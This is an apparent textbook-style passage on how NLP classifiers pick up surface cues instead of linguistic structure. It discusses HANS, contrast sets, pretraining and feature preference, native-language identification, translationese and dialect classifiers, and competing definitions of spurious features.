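Contrast sets take moderate effort, typically one to three minutes per altered item. They are better at detecting a problem than at identifying its cause, because an edit to a real review may change several words at once. Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A low score shows that a classifier mishandles the distinction, but a high score may only mean that the experts did not think of the variants on which it would fail.

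### When the training data fit both rules

HANS and contrast sets test a finished classifier. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies which rule a model adopts when its training data fit a linguistic rule and a surface rule equally well. Its Mixed Signals Generalization Set pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, making 20 tasks. In the task below, the linguistic rule is that the main verb ends in "-ing", and the surface rule is that the sentence contains "the".

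| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no | 1 |
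| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes | 0 |

Every sentence contains a verb in "-ing", so the model has to find the main verb rather than just look for the ending. The test sentences also come from different templates than the training sentences, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising a pattern.

Warstadt and colleagues measure the model's preference by the Matthews correlation between its answers and the linguistic labels. With *a* and *d* for the correct answers on sentences labelled 1 and 0, and *b* and *c* for the wrong answers of 1 and of 0, it is

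$$\text{linguistic bias} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(d+b)(d+c)}}$$

The value is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic rule, −1 if it always follows the surface rule, and 0 if it favours neither. A model that correctly classifies 40 of 50 sentences labelled 1 and 30 of 50 labelled 0 has a bias of about 0.41.

A model can only prefer a feature it can detect, so Warstadt and colleagues first trained each model on every feature separately, with no competing rule. They left out the results for features on which the correlation stayed below 0.7. They tested twelve versions of RoBERTa that they had pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words, along with the public version, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion. In some experiments they also replaced up to 1% of the training sentences with ones that contradicted the surface rule.

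| Pretraining text | Share of contradicting sentences at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | did not fully win even at 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | often won at 0%, but far from always |

Most of the models, including those with little pretraining, could detect most of the linguistic features, but models needed far more pretraining text to prefer those features. This difference is a strong reason not to treat a successful probe as evidence that a classifier uses a structure. The exact amount of text needed is less certain, because only one model was pretrained on the largest amount, and its text also came from more varied sources.

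The preference also depended on the cue, as the models rarely relied on sentence length over grammar but often relied on capitalisation over grammar. The public RoBERTa usually followed the grammatical rule even when the word "the" predicted the label perfectly, so a classifier will not necessarily learn a single-word shortcut because the training data allow it.

The percentages in the table are unlikely to carry over to ordinary training data. In MNLI, about 11% of the items relevant to the overlap shortcut contradict it, and BERT used it anyway. Warstadt and colleagues note that inference requires a mixture of syntax, word meaning and world knowledge, which is probably harder to learn than the form of a verb.

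### Large language models and invented languages

Larger models also follow cues in such tests. Zhou and colleagues reversed their planted cues at test time and found that their larger Llama models were not reliably more robust than the smaller ones. Further training did not stop LLaMA-3-8B from relying on a cue in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, where the model improved almost only on items that fitted the verb-frequency cue.

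*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, September 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with a different kind of test. It described the rules of fictional languages in ordinary English and asked models to write or translate by following them. The prompts contained no examples to imitate, and the rules required combinations that are rare or absent in real text, so a model that only reproduced familiar word patterns should have made mistakes.

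The tests covered GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and Qwen with and without step-by-step thinking, with 50 outputs per model and rule. Most rules came in three wordings so the results would not depend on one phrasing. One group of tasks compared telling a model to use something with merely mentioning it in the prompt, since a model may repeat a word simply because it appears there.

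For every rule, at least one model showed clear evidence of following it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues describe this as proof that such abstraction exists, but do not claim that the models understand language as people do. They also found that familiar patterns still constrained the outputs, and that the Llama model moved less clearly towards the rules.

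Unlike with HANS, a few successes are enough here to show that a model can do more than follow surface patterns, if those patterns make a correct answer very unlikely. But these models received the rule in words and were generating text, whereas a classifier trained on labelled reviews has to work out the rule from the labels. Being able to follow a stated rule also doesn't mean that a model will prefer it over a convenient cue.

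### Ten items for the film-review classifier

The investigator can build her own test by writing pairs of sentences that have opposite verdicts but are otherwise as alike as possible. The last two columns give the label that each rule predicts.

| | Sentence | Correct label | *Not* rule | Negation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The film is clever, not dull. | positive | **negative** | positive |
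| 2 | The film is dull, not clever. | negative | negative | negative |
| 3 | The film is clever, never dull. | positive | positive | positive |
| 4 | The film is dull, never clever. | negative | **positive** | negative |
| 5 | The film is not dull but clever. | positive | **negative** | positive |
| 6 | The film is not clever but dull. | negative | negative | negative |
| 7 | The film is never dull, always clever. | positive | positive | positive |
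| 8 | The film is never clever, always dull. | negative | **positive** | negative |
| 9 | Nobody in the audience found it dull. | positive | positive | positive |
| 10 | Nobody in the audience found it clever. | negative | **positive** | negative |

The classifier cannot use length to choose the label, because both sentences in a pair have the same number of words. It cannot use vocabulary in the first four pairs either, because the two sentences contain the same words in a different order. In the last pair the adjectives differ, but the adjective on its own suggests the wrong label. Sentences 1 and 3 differ only in "not" and "never", so if the classifier labels 1 negative and 3 positive, it is responding to the particular word.

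The pairs also vary the order of the adjectives, because a classifier tested on only the first four sentences could get them all right by relying on whichever adjective comes first. It is worth working out in advance how such alternative rules would score.

| The classifier follows | Correct out of 10 | Correct where the two rules differ (5) | Pairs fully correct (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The negation rule | 10 | 5 | 5 |
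| The *not* rule | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The first adjective | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The last adjective | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Always "negative" | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| "Not" or "never" directly before a positive adjective means "negative" | 9 | 4 | 4 |

The last rule in the table is nearly as successful as the negation rule, and they differ only on sentence 10. An investigator who wants to distinguish them should add more pairs with a distant negation, such as "I did not find the second half clever" and the same sentence with "dull" in place of "clever".

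Ten items are too few for a firm conclusion. Ten pairs of adjectives in the same five patterns would give 100 items but not 100 independent tests, because a classifier may handle one pattern well and another badly, as BERT did on HANS. The investigator should report each pattern separately and add new patterns as well as new adjectives. People who don't know the purpose of the test should also label the sentences, and the investigator should drop any on which they disagree.

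### Unfamiliar sentences

A classifier may fail on constructed sentences simply because they are strange. Ravuru and Srivastava report that the film reviews in the IMDB collection average 231 tokens (words or parts of words), so a classifier trained on them may have had no six-word reviews in its training data. The HANS items are also unusual, since few people would write a sentence like "The doctor near the actor danced".

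The investigator can make the test sentences less strange in advance. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, and when a test sentence depended on how a verb can be used, they chose only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant use. For the film-review classifier, the investigator can choose adjectives that are common in the training reviews and check that the classifier labels "The film is clever" positive and "The film is dull" negative. She can also place each test sentence in the same neutral passage to bring the text closer to the usual review length.

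Human accuracy helps show whether a model does worse because the test items are harder. On HANS, three linguists got 97% right and crowd workers 76%. Other crowd workers had scored 92% on MNLI in a separate study, so the HANS items are harder than ordinary ones. Unlike BERT, however, the HANS crowd workers did about equally well on items with and without entailment (75% and 77%). On the altered film reviews, human accuracy fell by 0.4 points and BERT's by 9.6. On one of the reading-comprehension datasets, people lost 6.8 points and the model 15.1, so part of the model's drop may come from harder questions.

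The pattern of errors can also help distinguish reliance on a cue from mere confusion. A confused classifier should make mistakes on sentences where cue and structure agree as well as on those where they differ. BERT's near-perfect scores on the entailment items in HANS don't rule out confusion, because every hypothesis overlaps completely with its premise. A classifier that answers "entailment" whenever it is confused would therefore get the same scores as one that relies on overlap. The ten film sentences can separate the two because the *not* rule predicts "negative" for some and "positive" for others, so a classifier that defaults to one label could not match all its predictions.

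Retraining tests whether the model can handle the sentences at all. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new items built like those in HANS to MNLI's training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100% in every category, and its MNLI score did not get worse. BERT therefore had not failed originally because it was unable to process such sentences, although it might only have memorised the templates. To check, they left some sentence types out of the added training data and tested BERT on those.

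BERT sometimes applied what it had learned to new types of sentence. On items like "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", which does not entail that the senator saw the actor, its accuracy rose from 1% to 93% even though it had seen none of this type. But with passives, when the added data included only ones that entailed their hypotheses, BERT got every passive without entailment wrong, and vice versa. McCoy and colleagues suggest that when the only passives added were ones without entailment, BERT learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment, which is a new shortcut in place of the old one.

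## Three comparisons with established linguistic findings

Linguists had described the useful signals for some classification tasks long before anyone trained a classifier. Three examples are identifying a writer's first language, telling translations from original texts, and telling dialects apart. In all three, classifiers learned patterns that linguists expected, but also names, topics and differences between the collections the texts came from.

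### The first language behind an English text

In linguistics, transfer is the influence of a first language on a second. By the 1950s, linguists were comparing pairs of languages to predict where learners would have trouble. Transfer doesn't always cause mistakes. Learners may overuse a correct English phrase because it resembles one in their own language, or avoid a construction that their language lacks. A classifier that relies on transfer should therefore respond to unusually rare patterns as well as unusually frequent ones.

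However, a classifier can use easier signals. In *Reconstructing Native Language Typology from Foreign Language Usage*, Berzak, Reichart and Katz (2014) report that in preliminary experiments, the strongest features for identifying Chinese writers were strings such as "China" and "in China". Similar strings dominated for the other languages. These strings indicate where a writer probably lives, but are unrelated to how the writer's native language affects their English.

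Berzak and colleagues gave their classifier only parts of speech, word endings such as "-ing", and grammatical relations (for example, an adjective to the right of a plural noun), not the words themselves. The data were 1,228 exam essays by speakers of 14 languages.

Instead of reading individual rules, they measured how easily the classifier confused two languages, and compared this with how similar the languages are according to WALS. If p̄(b | a) is the average probability that the classifier gives to language b on essays by speakers of language a, the similarity of the two languages is

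$$S(a,b) = \frac{1}{2}\big[\bar{p}(b \mid a) + \bar{p}(a \mid b)\big]$$

The correlation with the similarities from WALS was 0.59 using all the features that WALS documents for both languages in each pair, and 0.50 using only the 32 features with known values for all 14 languages. Russian and Polish were close neighbours by either measure, as were Japanese and Korean, and Chinese and Thai.

This is good evidence that the classifier picked up something related to the structure of the first language, though it does not identify the structure. The evidence is weaker than the 91 language pairs suggest, because the pairs are not independent: each of the 14 languages occurs in 13 of them. Speakers of similar languages also often live near one another, so they may have learned English in similar ways.

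The classifier's confusions could also fill gaps in WALS. To predict a feature of one language, Berzak and colleagues took the most common value among the languages whose speakers wrote the most similar English. This gave the right value 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the best method that used the languages' own WALS entries. They give no result for a method that ignores similarity, such as always choosing the most common value, so it is hard to say how much the essays contributed to the 72.2%.

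### Reading the weights

Other researchers kept the words and looked at how the classifier used them. Malmasi and Dras (2014), in *Language Transfer Hypotheses with Linear SVM Weights*, used TOEFL11, a collection of 12,100 exam essays by speakers of 11 languages. For each language, they trained linear classifiers to separate its speakers from the rest. A large positive weight means the group uses a pattern more than the other groups do, and a large negative weight means the group uses it less. Berti, Esuli and Sebastiani (2022), in *Unravelling Interlanguage Facts via Explainable Machine Learning*, examined the weights of such classifiers for Spanish and Italian. For Spanish, they used EFCAMDAT2, a collection of writing tasks from an online English school.

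The table shows some of the patterns and the explanations the researchers offer.

| First language | Pattern in English | Possible origin |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | "That" as the subject of a verb, overused | *Que* can mean "that", "which" or "who" |
| Spanish | "No" before a noun, underused | Spanish uses *ningún* here, not *no* |
| Spanish | "Because is ugly" | Spanish leaves out this kind of subject pronoun |
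| Spanish | "Diferent" | *Diferente* |
| Italian | "I think that", overused | *Penso che* |
| Italian | "Infact" | *Infatti* |
| German | "There is", overused | *Es gibt* is common in German |
| Chinese | "An" and "these" before nouns, underused | Known difficulties with English articles |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | "However" and "first", overused | Unexplained, possibly teaching |

The spelling mistakes are the most convincing evidence. Malmasi and Dras found "diferent" in the exam essays, and Berti and colleagues found it in the texts from the online school. "Infact" had almost the same weight in both collections (2.94 and 2.87). The writers answered different questions in each collection, so topic is unlikely to explain the match.

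Neither study reports how many of the highest-ranked patterns had a linguistic explanation. Malmasi and Dras chose their examples to show a variety of languages and features, and Berti and colleagues set aside the names, which had the largest weights for Spanish. We therefore can't calculate a success rate to compare with AUTOLEX's.

The researchers also explained the patterns only after seeing them, and not every explanation holds up. Italian writers used many colons, and Berti and colleagues suggest that this is misuse, since English allows a colon only before a list. But English also allows a colon before an explanation, and one of their examples of misuse, "one thing seems clear: long term scars", is normal. Italians may well use more colons than other learners, but this supposed mistake doesn't explain why.

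Another doubtful case is "de", which had the largest weight for Spanish apart from names. Berti and colleagues found examples such as "de train" and attribute them to Spanish lacking the "th" sound in English "the". That is plausible, but "de" also occurs in many Spanish names, such as *Ciudad de México*. Names were strong cues in this collection, so part of the weight may come from them.

Some real patterns may have nothing to do with transfer. More than half of the Korean writers' essays contained a sentence beginning with "however", which Malmasi and Dras suggest might be due to a widely used textbook. They also mention that classifiers have trouble telling Hindi and Telugu speakers apart, although the languages belong to different families, and that researchers attribute this to shared culture and teaching. The two languages also share some grammar, such as putting the verb last, so transfer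 could still play a part.

The most accurate classifiers may be hard to compare with linguistic findings. In *Can string kernels pass the test of time in Native Language Identification?*, Ionescu and Popescu (2017) compared texts by the strings of five to nine characters they share, rather than by their words. This gave an F1 score of about 87% on essays by speakers of 11 languages, with the essay questions balanced across the languages. A string may contain a misspelling, a word ending or parts of two neighbouring words, so a linguist would have to work out what each string represents.

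In their development tests, the same kind of classifier got 84.6% right on essays but only 58.7% on transcripts of spoken answers, for which strings of five to seven characters worked best. One likely reason is that the transcripts have the transcriber's spelling, though spoken answers may also differ from essays in other ways. Topic words seem to matter less for character strings. Brooke and Hirst (2012) describe an earlier classifier of this kind that reached 66% and lost only a little accuracy when its developers removed the dominant topic words.

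### Translated or original German

Translated texts differ systematically from texts originally written in the same language. Linguists have found that translations carry traces of the source language, tend to be simpler, and often spell out what the original left implicit. These differences are small in professional translations, so a classifier may learn to use anything else that separates the two groups.

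*Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification* (Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues, 2023) studied 42,000 German paragraphs from European Parliament debates, half originally written in German and half translated from Spanish. An earlier study had shown that BERT used place names to classify these texts, because the translations mentioned more places in Spain and the originals more places in Germany.

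To find out how far topic in general could reveal the answer, Borah and colleagues had a program sort the paragraphs into topics without seeing the labels. They then counted how many paragraphs one would classify correctly by choosing the more common label in each topic. With O_i originals and T_i translations in topic i, and M paragraphs in total, the measure is

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_i \max(O_i, T_i)$$

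Suppose there are only two topics. Fisheries has 100 paragraphs, 80 of them translations, and the budget has 400, 220 of them originals. Choosing "translation" for every fisheries paragraph and "original" for every budget paragraph labels (80 + 220)/500 = 0.60 of them correctly. When the two labels are equally common, a value of 0.5 would mean that topic doesn't help predict the label. A value of 1 would mean that topic determines the label.

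Borah and colleagues tried two topic programs. With the first, they varied the number of topics from 2 to 500 and got the highest values, about 0.61 to 0.62, with 10 to 30 topics. The second set the number automatically at 207 and reached 0.62. They call this value the "topic floor" and recommend using it as the baseline instead of 0.5. They also showed that BERT can recognise the topics by training it to predict which of the 207 a paragraph belonged to, which it did correctly 57% of the time.

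The measure rises by chance as the number of topics grows, because small groups are rarely split exactly in half. With two equally common labels and n paragraphs per topic, the value expected by chance is roughly

$$0.5 + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For 207 topics of equal size, n is about 203 and the expected value is 0.53. For 20 topics, the expected value is 0.51. The result for 10 to 30 topics is therefore slightly better evidence of a link between topic and label than the same value for 207 topics.

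Borah and colleagues describe 0.62 as an upper bound on how well topic can predict the label. This seems too strong, since the calculation uses only one topic per paragraph, and a classifier can also use finer details, such as the mention of a particular Spanish city in a paragraph about fisheries. The measure can also overstate how well topic predicts the label, because a program that groups paragraphs by their words may group them partly by traces of translation, as Borah and colleagues acknowledge.

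The same calculation works when the topics are known. Berti and colleagues list how many TOEFL11 essays the speakers of each language wrote on each of the eight exam questions. Some of the counts are uneven, with only 12 Italian essays on the sixth question compared with 157 Spanish ones. But choosing the most common language for each question would classify only 1,381 of the 12,100 essays correctly, or 11.4%, compared with 9.1% for guessing. The exam question therefore can't explain much of the accuracy of about 80% that classifiers achieve on these essays.

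Borah and colleagues also tested the effect of names directly. They used a program to replace each name in the German paragraphs with a marker for a person, place or organisation, and trained and tested BERT with and without this change.

| Training texts | Test texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Original wording | 0.92 |
| Original wording | Names masked | 0.90 |
| Names masked | Original wording | 0.89 |
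| Names masked | Names masked | 0.89 |
| Parts of speech only | Parts of speech only | 0.78 |

Masking the names in both training and test texts reduced BERT's performance by about 3 percentage points, and Borah and colleagues conclude that names explain only a small part of it. The true effect of names may be larger. When the researchers checked the masking program on 800 sentences from the same debates, it found only 42% of the names, and 35% of what it marked was not a name. Even perfect masking would leave some information, since the markers that replace names still show how many people and places a paragraph mentions.

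Only some of the words that mattered most after masking suggest a linguistic pattern. For translations, many of these words were verbs in the simple past, such as *besuchte* ("visited") and *schrieb* ("wrote"). The earlier study had suggested that its translators, who worked from transcribed speeches, may have used such verbs because they preferred a more written style. If so, the pattern is linguistically recognisable but may not distinguish translated novels from original ones. The list for translations also included *Planeten* ("planets") and *Priester* ("priest"), which look more like topic words. The list for originals included *Alpen* ("Alps"), a place name that the masking should have removed.

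Given only parts of speech, BERT could not use place names or other topic words directly, but it still reached 0.78. Tags for several kinds of pronoun pointed to translations, while adverb tags pointed to originals. Borah and colleagues note that an earlier study of translations also found adverbs among the most useful features. The fall from 0.89 to 0.78 does not show how much the classifier had relied on topic, because removing the words also removes real traces of translation. The part-of-speech model was also smaller and was trained on much less text.

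### Words that identify a dialect

Dialectologists look for words that occur in one variety of a language and not in others. A pineapple, for example, is *bōluó* in mainland China and *fènglí* in Taiwan. In *Extracting Lexical Features from Dialects via Interpretable Dialect Classifiers*, Xie, Ahia and colleagues (2024) tried to extract such words from classifiers. They used Mandarin from the mainland and Taiwan, standard Italian and regional varieties such as Sicilian, and Low Saxon dialects from Germany and the Netherlands. The classifiers were right 98.7% of the time on average across 21 pairs of varieties.

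The main method removes one word at a time from a sentence and records how much the probability of the predicted label changes. Xie and colleagues took the influential words from correctly classified sentences, kept only those unique to one variety, and ranked them by a measure that favours words concentrated in few texts.

They checked the results in two ways. For the first check, they took distinctive words from existing resources, such as a list of Mandarin word pairs and a description of Low Saxon dialects. They then calculated the pick-up rate:

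$$\text{pick-up rate} = \frac{\text{times the word appears in an explanation}}{\text{times the word occurs in the texts}}$$

In the Eastphalian dialect of Low Saxon, "me" is *mik*, while most other dialects have *mi*. The method picked *mik* as evidence for Eastphalian in 17 of its 34 occurrences in the test texts, or 50%. The average rates for the Mandarin words were 39% for the mainland and 33% for Taiwan. The method never picked a Mandarin word as evidence for the wrong variety.

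This last result is less impressive than it sounds, because a word that occurs only in Taiwanese texts can point to the wrong variety only when the classifier makes a mistake, and it makes very few. The pick-up rates are also hard to judge without knowing how often the method picks ordinary words. For a rough comparison, words ending in "-en" in another Low Saxon test, a very mixed group with over 21,000 occurrences, had a combined rate of about 20%. The known Low Saxon words in the smaller test set had rates of 24% to 50%, so some were not much higher.

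The other test was of a grammatical feature, the ending of present-tense plural verbs, which is "-en" in some Low Saxon dialects and "-et" in others. The method picked words ending in "-et" as evidence for the correct group of dialects only 1% of the time, but as evidence for the other group 24% of the time. Xie and colleagues suggest that too many other words have the same ending. Without a program that can recognise present-tense verbs in these dialects, the test can't show whether the classifier uses the ending.

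For the second check, people who knew the varieties judged each variety's 20 highest-ranked words. They could assign a word to one variety, both or neither. Three people judged the Mandarin words, and one judged the Sicilian and Italian words.

| Extracted as typical of | Judged typical of it alone | Judged to belong to both | Judged typical of the other variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland Mandarin | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0% |
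| Taiwan Mandarin | 89.5% | 0% | 10.5% |
| Sicilian | 45.0% | 40.0% | 15.0% |
| Italian | 63.2% | 36.8% | 0% |

The Mandarin words did much better than those from a simple baseline, which ranked words by frequency without a classifier and scored 70% for the mainland and 60% for Taiwan. But the mainland uses simplified Chinese characters and Taiwan uses traditional ones. The word *shū* ("book") is used in both places but written differently in each, so the program would treat each form as unique to one variety. The judges might also assign it to one variety because of its script. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the scripts make classification easy, which is why they added the Low Saxon tests. They could also have converted all the Mandarin texts to one script and retrained the classifier.

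The Sicilian and Italian results have a different weakness. The Sicilian texts came from Wikipedia, but the standard Italian ones came from the European Parliament. Xie and colleagues attribute the many shared words to the overlap between the two vocabularies. But a shared word can help the classifier only if it is more common in one collection than in the other, and that could easily be because one contains encyclopaedia articles and the other political speeches. A judge who sees only the word cannot tell whether this is the cause.

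### What each precaution removes

Berti and colleagues masked progressively more of the text and trained a new classifier each time, so their results show how much each step reduces accuracy. They used posts from the discussion site Reddit as well as the two collections of learners' texts. The table gives accuracy in per cent for classifiers given single items and sequences of two or three. Guessing among the 11 languages in each collection would give 9.1%.

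| The classifier sees | TOEFL11 | EFCAMDAT2 | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 81.6 | 54.8 | 39.7 |
| Words, with names masked | 80.9 | 44.7 | 34.2 |
| Words, with all nouns masked | 75.9 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| Parts of speech | 58.3 | 29.0 | 19.1 |
| Grammatical relations | 51.8 | 24.2 | 15.7 |

Masking names lowered the score by 10 points on EFCAMDAT2 but by less than 1 on TOEFL11, whose creators had already removed most names. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of names for each collection. On EFCAMDAT2, where learners often write about their own lives, a high score with all words included would be poor evidence that the classifier had learned about transfer.

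Masking all nouns removes more of the topic, but also some genuine transfer. Malmasi and Dras found that Spanish speakers write "responsability" and "conclution", based on *responsabilidad* and *conclusión*, and a classifier without access to nouns can't use these mistakes. A classifier restricted to parts of speech also can't use "infact" or "diferent", but it could still detect the missing subject in "because is ugly", where a verb directly follows the conjunction.

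Even parts of speech can reflect the topic. A learner introducing herself in an email will use many pronouns and present-tense verbs, while one describing a holiday will use the past tense. If speakers of one language did the first task more often, a classifier could use this difference to guess their language from part-of-speech tags alone.

Instead of masking whole classes of words, an investigator can remove only the expressions that depend on the topic. Yang, Liu and Wulff (2025), in *Using NLI to Identify Potential Collocation Transfer in L2 English*, did this for collocations, which are words that often occur together, such as "hold" and "discussion". They used about 5,600 student essays by speakers of 15 languages. For each collocation in a language group, they calculated how evenly it was spread over the essay questions:

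$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_T p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of the essays containing the collocation that answer question i, and T is the number of different questions in the group. H is 0 if the collocation occurs with only one question and 1 if it is spread evenly over all of them. Removing collocations with H below 0.25 left about 1,800. Using these, a linear classifier got 61% right, compared with 17% for always choosing the largest group.

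The threshold is fairly lenient. If a group answered 40 questions, a collocation that occurs equally often with three of them has a value of 0.30 and stays in. The filter therefore removes expressions tied to one or two questions, but many that depend on a few related questions can remain. Yang and colleagues compared the strongest collocations for two of the languages with earlier research and concluded that the method can help find transfer. They deliberately left out large language models, which might be more accurate but are harder to interpret.

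An expert can notice that a pattern has no known linguistic explanation, as with "however" in the Korean essays, or that a supposedly Sicilian word is actually Italian. But expert checking does not remove anything from the classifier. When Berti and colleagues set aside the names in their Spanish list, the classifier kept using them.

Yang and colleagues describe a stricter standard used in research on transfer. Members of a group must use a pattern in similar ways, they must differ from other groups in how they use it, and the same pattern must occur when they write in their first language. A classifier's weights provide evidence for the first two conditions but not the third. To test the third condition for "I think that", an investigator would have to check whether Italians use *penso che* more often than speakers of other languages use their equivalents. Berti and colleagues say this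 evidence is still missing. The same check on Korean texts could help determine whether Korean writers' use of "however" comes from their first language or from a textbook.

None of these precautions helps much if the texts for each label come from a different source. Berti and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell native from non-native writers of English. In one experiment, the non-native texts came from EFCAMDAT2 and the native ones from a collection of essays by British and American students. In another, both came from Reddit. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

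| The classifier sees | Different sources | Both from Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 99.2 | 76.5 |
| Sequences of three parts of speech | 97.1 | 64.1 |
| Sentence lengths only | 88.4 | 52.9 |

Non-native Reddit users write fluent English, so some of the difference is expected. But it is hard to believe that sentence length alone identifies a non-native writer 88% of the time, and Berti and colleagues suspect that the task was easier because people wrote the texts in different settings. Stehwien and Pado raise the related problem that a classifier trained on learners' essays about personal experiences is presumably of limited use for phishing emails. Masking the names would not have revealed the problem in the first experiment, because accuracy was still 97% without any words. The investigator needs native and non-native texts from the same source, as in the Reddit experiment.

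## What agreement and disagreement with experts show

A match between a classifier's rule and a linguistic structure is not enough to show that the classifier labels texts much as a competent reader would. The classifier must also use the rule, including on texts from other sources, and the structure must be a good reason for the label. Researchers disagree about what counts as a good reason, including whether words such as "not" qualify.

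### Is "not" a spurious cue?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. In a task that requires language understanding, they argue, no single word should reveal anything about the label. With K labels, every word x_i and every label y should satisfy

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{K}$$

By this standard, even "amazing" is a spurious cue in film reviews, because a competent speaker knows that it can also appear in a negative review. Gardner and colleagues accept that a developer who only wants accurate labels can use such words. They intend their condition for testing whether a machine understands how people express opinions.

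They use a z-test to find words that violate the condition. In the invented reviews that illustrated the odds ratio, "not" occurred in 300 reviews, of which 200 were negative. This gives

$$z = \frac{0.667 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 300}} \approx 5.8$$

Testing all 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary at the chosen strict level gives a threshold of about 5, so "not" clearly violates the condition. In a large collection, however, very small deviations are enough to exceed the threshold. A word in 10,000 reviews does so if 52.5% of them are negative.

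Such deviations can arise easily. Suppose writers discard a share r of their positive texts containing "not" and write something else instead. The share of negative texts among those with "not" is then 1/(2 − r), which for r = ½ gives the 200 out of 300 above. Collecting more texts from the same writers makes this bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

Models learn these biases. When Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI a single word as its entire input, it assigned contradiction a probability 12.5 points higher for words with a high z for contradiction than for words with a low z. But they make an exception to their condition. In English, a phrase with "of" almost never attaches to the verb "have", and they do not count this regularity as an artifact. Apparently, one has to know the language to decide which correlations are suspicious.

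Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, makes this need for knowledge his main argument. He contrasts Gardner and colleagues' condition with one about what happens when someone changes the feature. Let Y(X_i = x) be the correct label that a text would have if someone set feature X_i to x and left everything else as it was. The label is invariant to the feature if, for all values x and x′,

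$$Y(X_i = x) = Y(X_i = x')$$

Replacing Spielberg's name with another director's doesn't change a review's verdict, so the verdict is invariant to the name. The name can still be informative if his films tend to get praise. A cue that is informative even though the label is invariant to it is a shortcut in the causal sense. The verdict does depend on "not", since removing the word from "The jokes are not funny" reverses it.

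Eisenstein shows with a toy grammar that neither condition implies the other. The positive sentences are "the pizza was delicious" and "the pizza wasn't disappointing", and the negative ones are "the pizza was disappointing" and "the pizza wasn't delicious". Let β₊ be the share of positive sentences without a negation, and β₋ the share of negative sentences without one. On its own, the negation is uninformative only if β₊ = β₋, and the adjective only if β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both equalities hold only if half of the sentences of each kind contain a negation.

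Real people will hardly ever do so. Suppose β₊ is 0.9 and β₋ is 0.8, with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. Two thirds of the negated sentences are then negative, and 82% of the sentences with a positive adjective are positive, even if the data were collected carefully. If β₊ and β₋ were both ½, neither word would help predict the sentiment on its own, but changing either word would still reverse it.

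Eisenstein's condition treats "not" exactly like the adjective, so it can't explain why a link between "not" and "negative" seems more suspicious than one between "delicious" and "positive". Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a distinction that does. For a feature value x and a label y, they define the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS):

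$$\mathrm{PN} = p\big(Y(X_i \neq x) \neq y \mid X_i = x,\ Y = y\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = p\big(Y(X_i = x) = y \mid X_i \neq x,\ Y \neq y\big)$$

PN is the chance that a text with the feature and the label would lose the label if someone replaced the feature. PS is the chance that a text with neither would gain the label if someone added the feature. Both are averages over the contexts where the feature might occur. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the extent that its PS is below 1. They call spurious features with a low PN irrelevant and those with a high PN necessary.

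To estimate PN for natural language inference, they had a language model replace words in 20 examples and labelled the results themselves. They obtained 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. With 20 examples, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.8 is wide, from about 0.58 to 0.92, but even its lower end is far from zero.

The probability of necessity (PN) of "not" could be quite different for film reviews, and could vary with their length. In "The jokes are not funny", removing "not" reverses the verdict. In a 200-word review with several complaints, removing one "not" usually wouldn't change the verdict, so the PN would be low.

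| Account | "Spielberg" | "Not" |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues: no word should be informative on its own | Spurious | Spurious |
| Eisenstein: a cue is suspect if it is informative but changing it leaves the label as it was | Spurious | Not spurious, because changing it can reverse the verdict |
| Joshi and colleagues: how necessary and how sufficient is the cue? | Irrelevant (PN and PS near 0) | Necessary in short reviews, but not sufficient |

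Joshi and colleagues give the most useful account here because they specify that a good classifier should use "not", but only together with the words it applies to. Applied strictly, their account would make the negation rule spurious too, since "The jokes are not funny, but I loved every minute" is a positive review. They admit that context can change the effect of almost any feature, and suggest treating a feature as non-spurious if its probability of sufficiency (PS) is high.

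The distinction also affects which tests make sense. Something is wrong if deleting Spielberg's name changes the classifier's output, but a sound classifier may change its output when "not" is deleted, because a careful reader's verdict would change too. The investigator therefore has to keep "not" and vary the words around it, which creates new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with word overlap. On items with high overlap but no entailment, RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% when the items came from HANS and 93.6% when they came from MNLI, while BERT scored 12.9% and 82.5%.

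They attribute the gap to constructions in HANS that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives. The negation shortcut in MNLI's training data may also have raised the MNLI scores.

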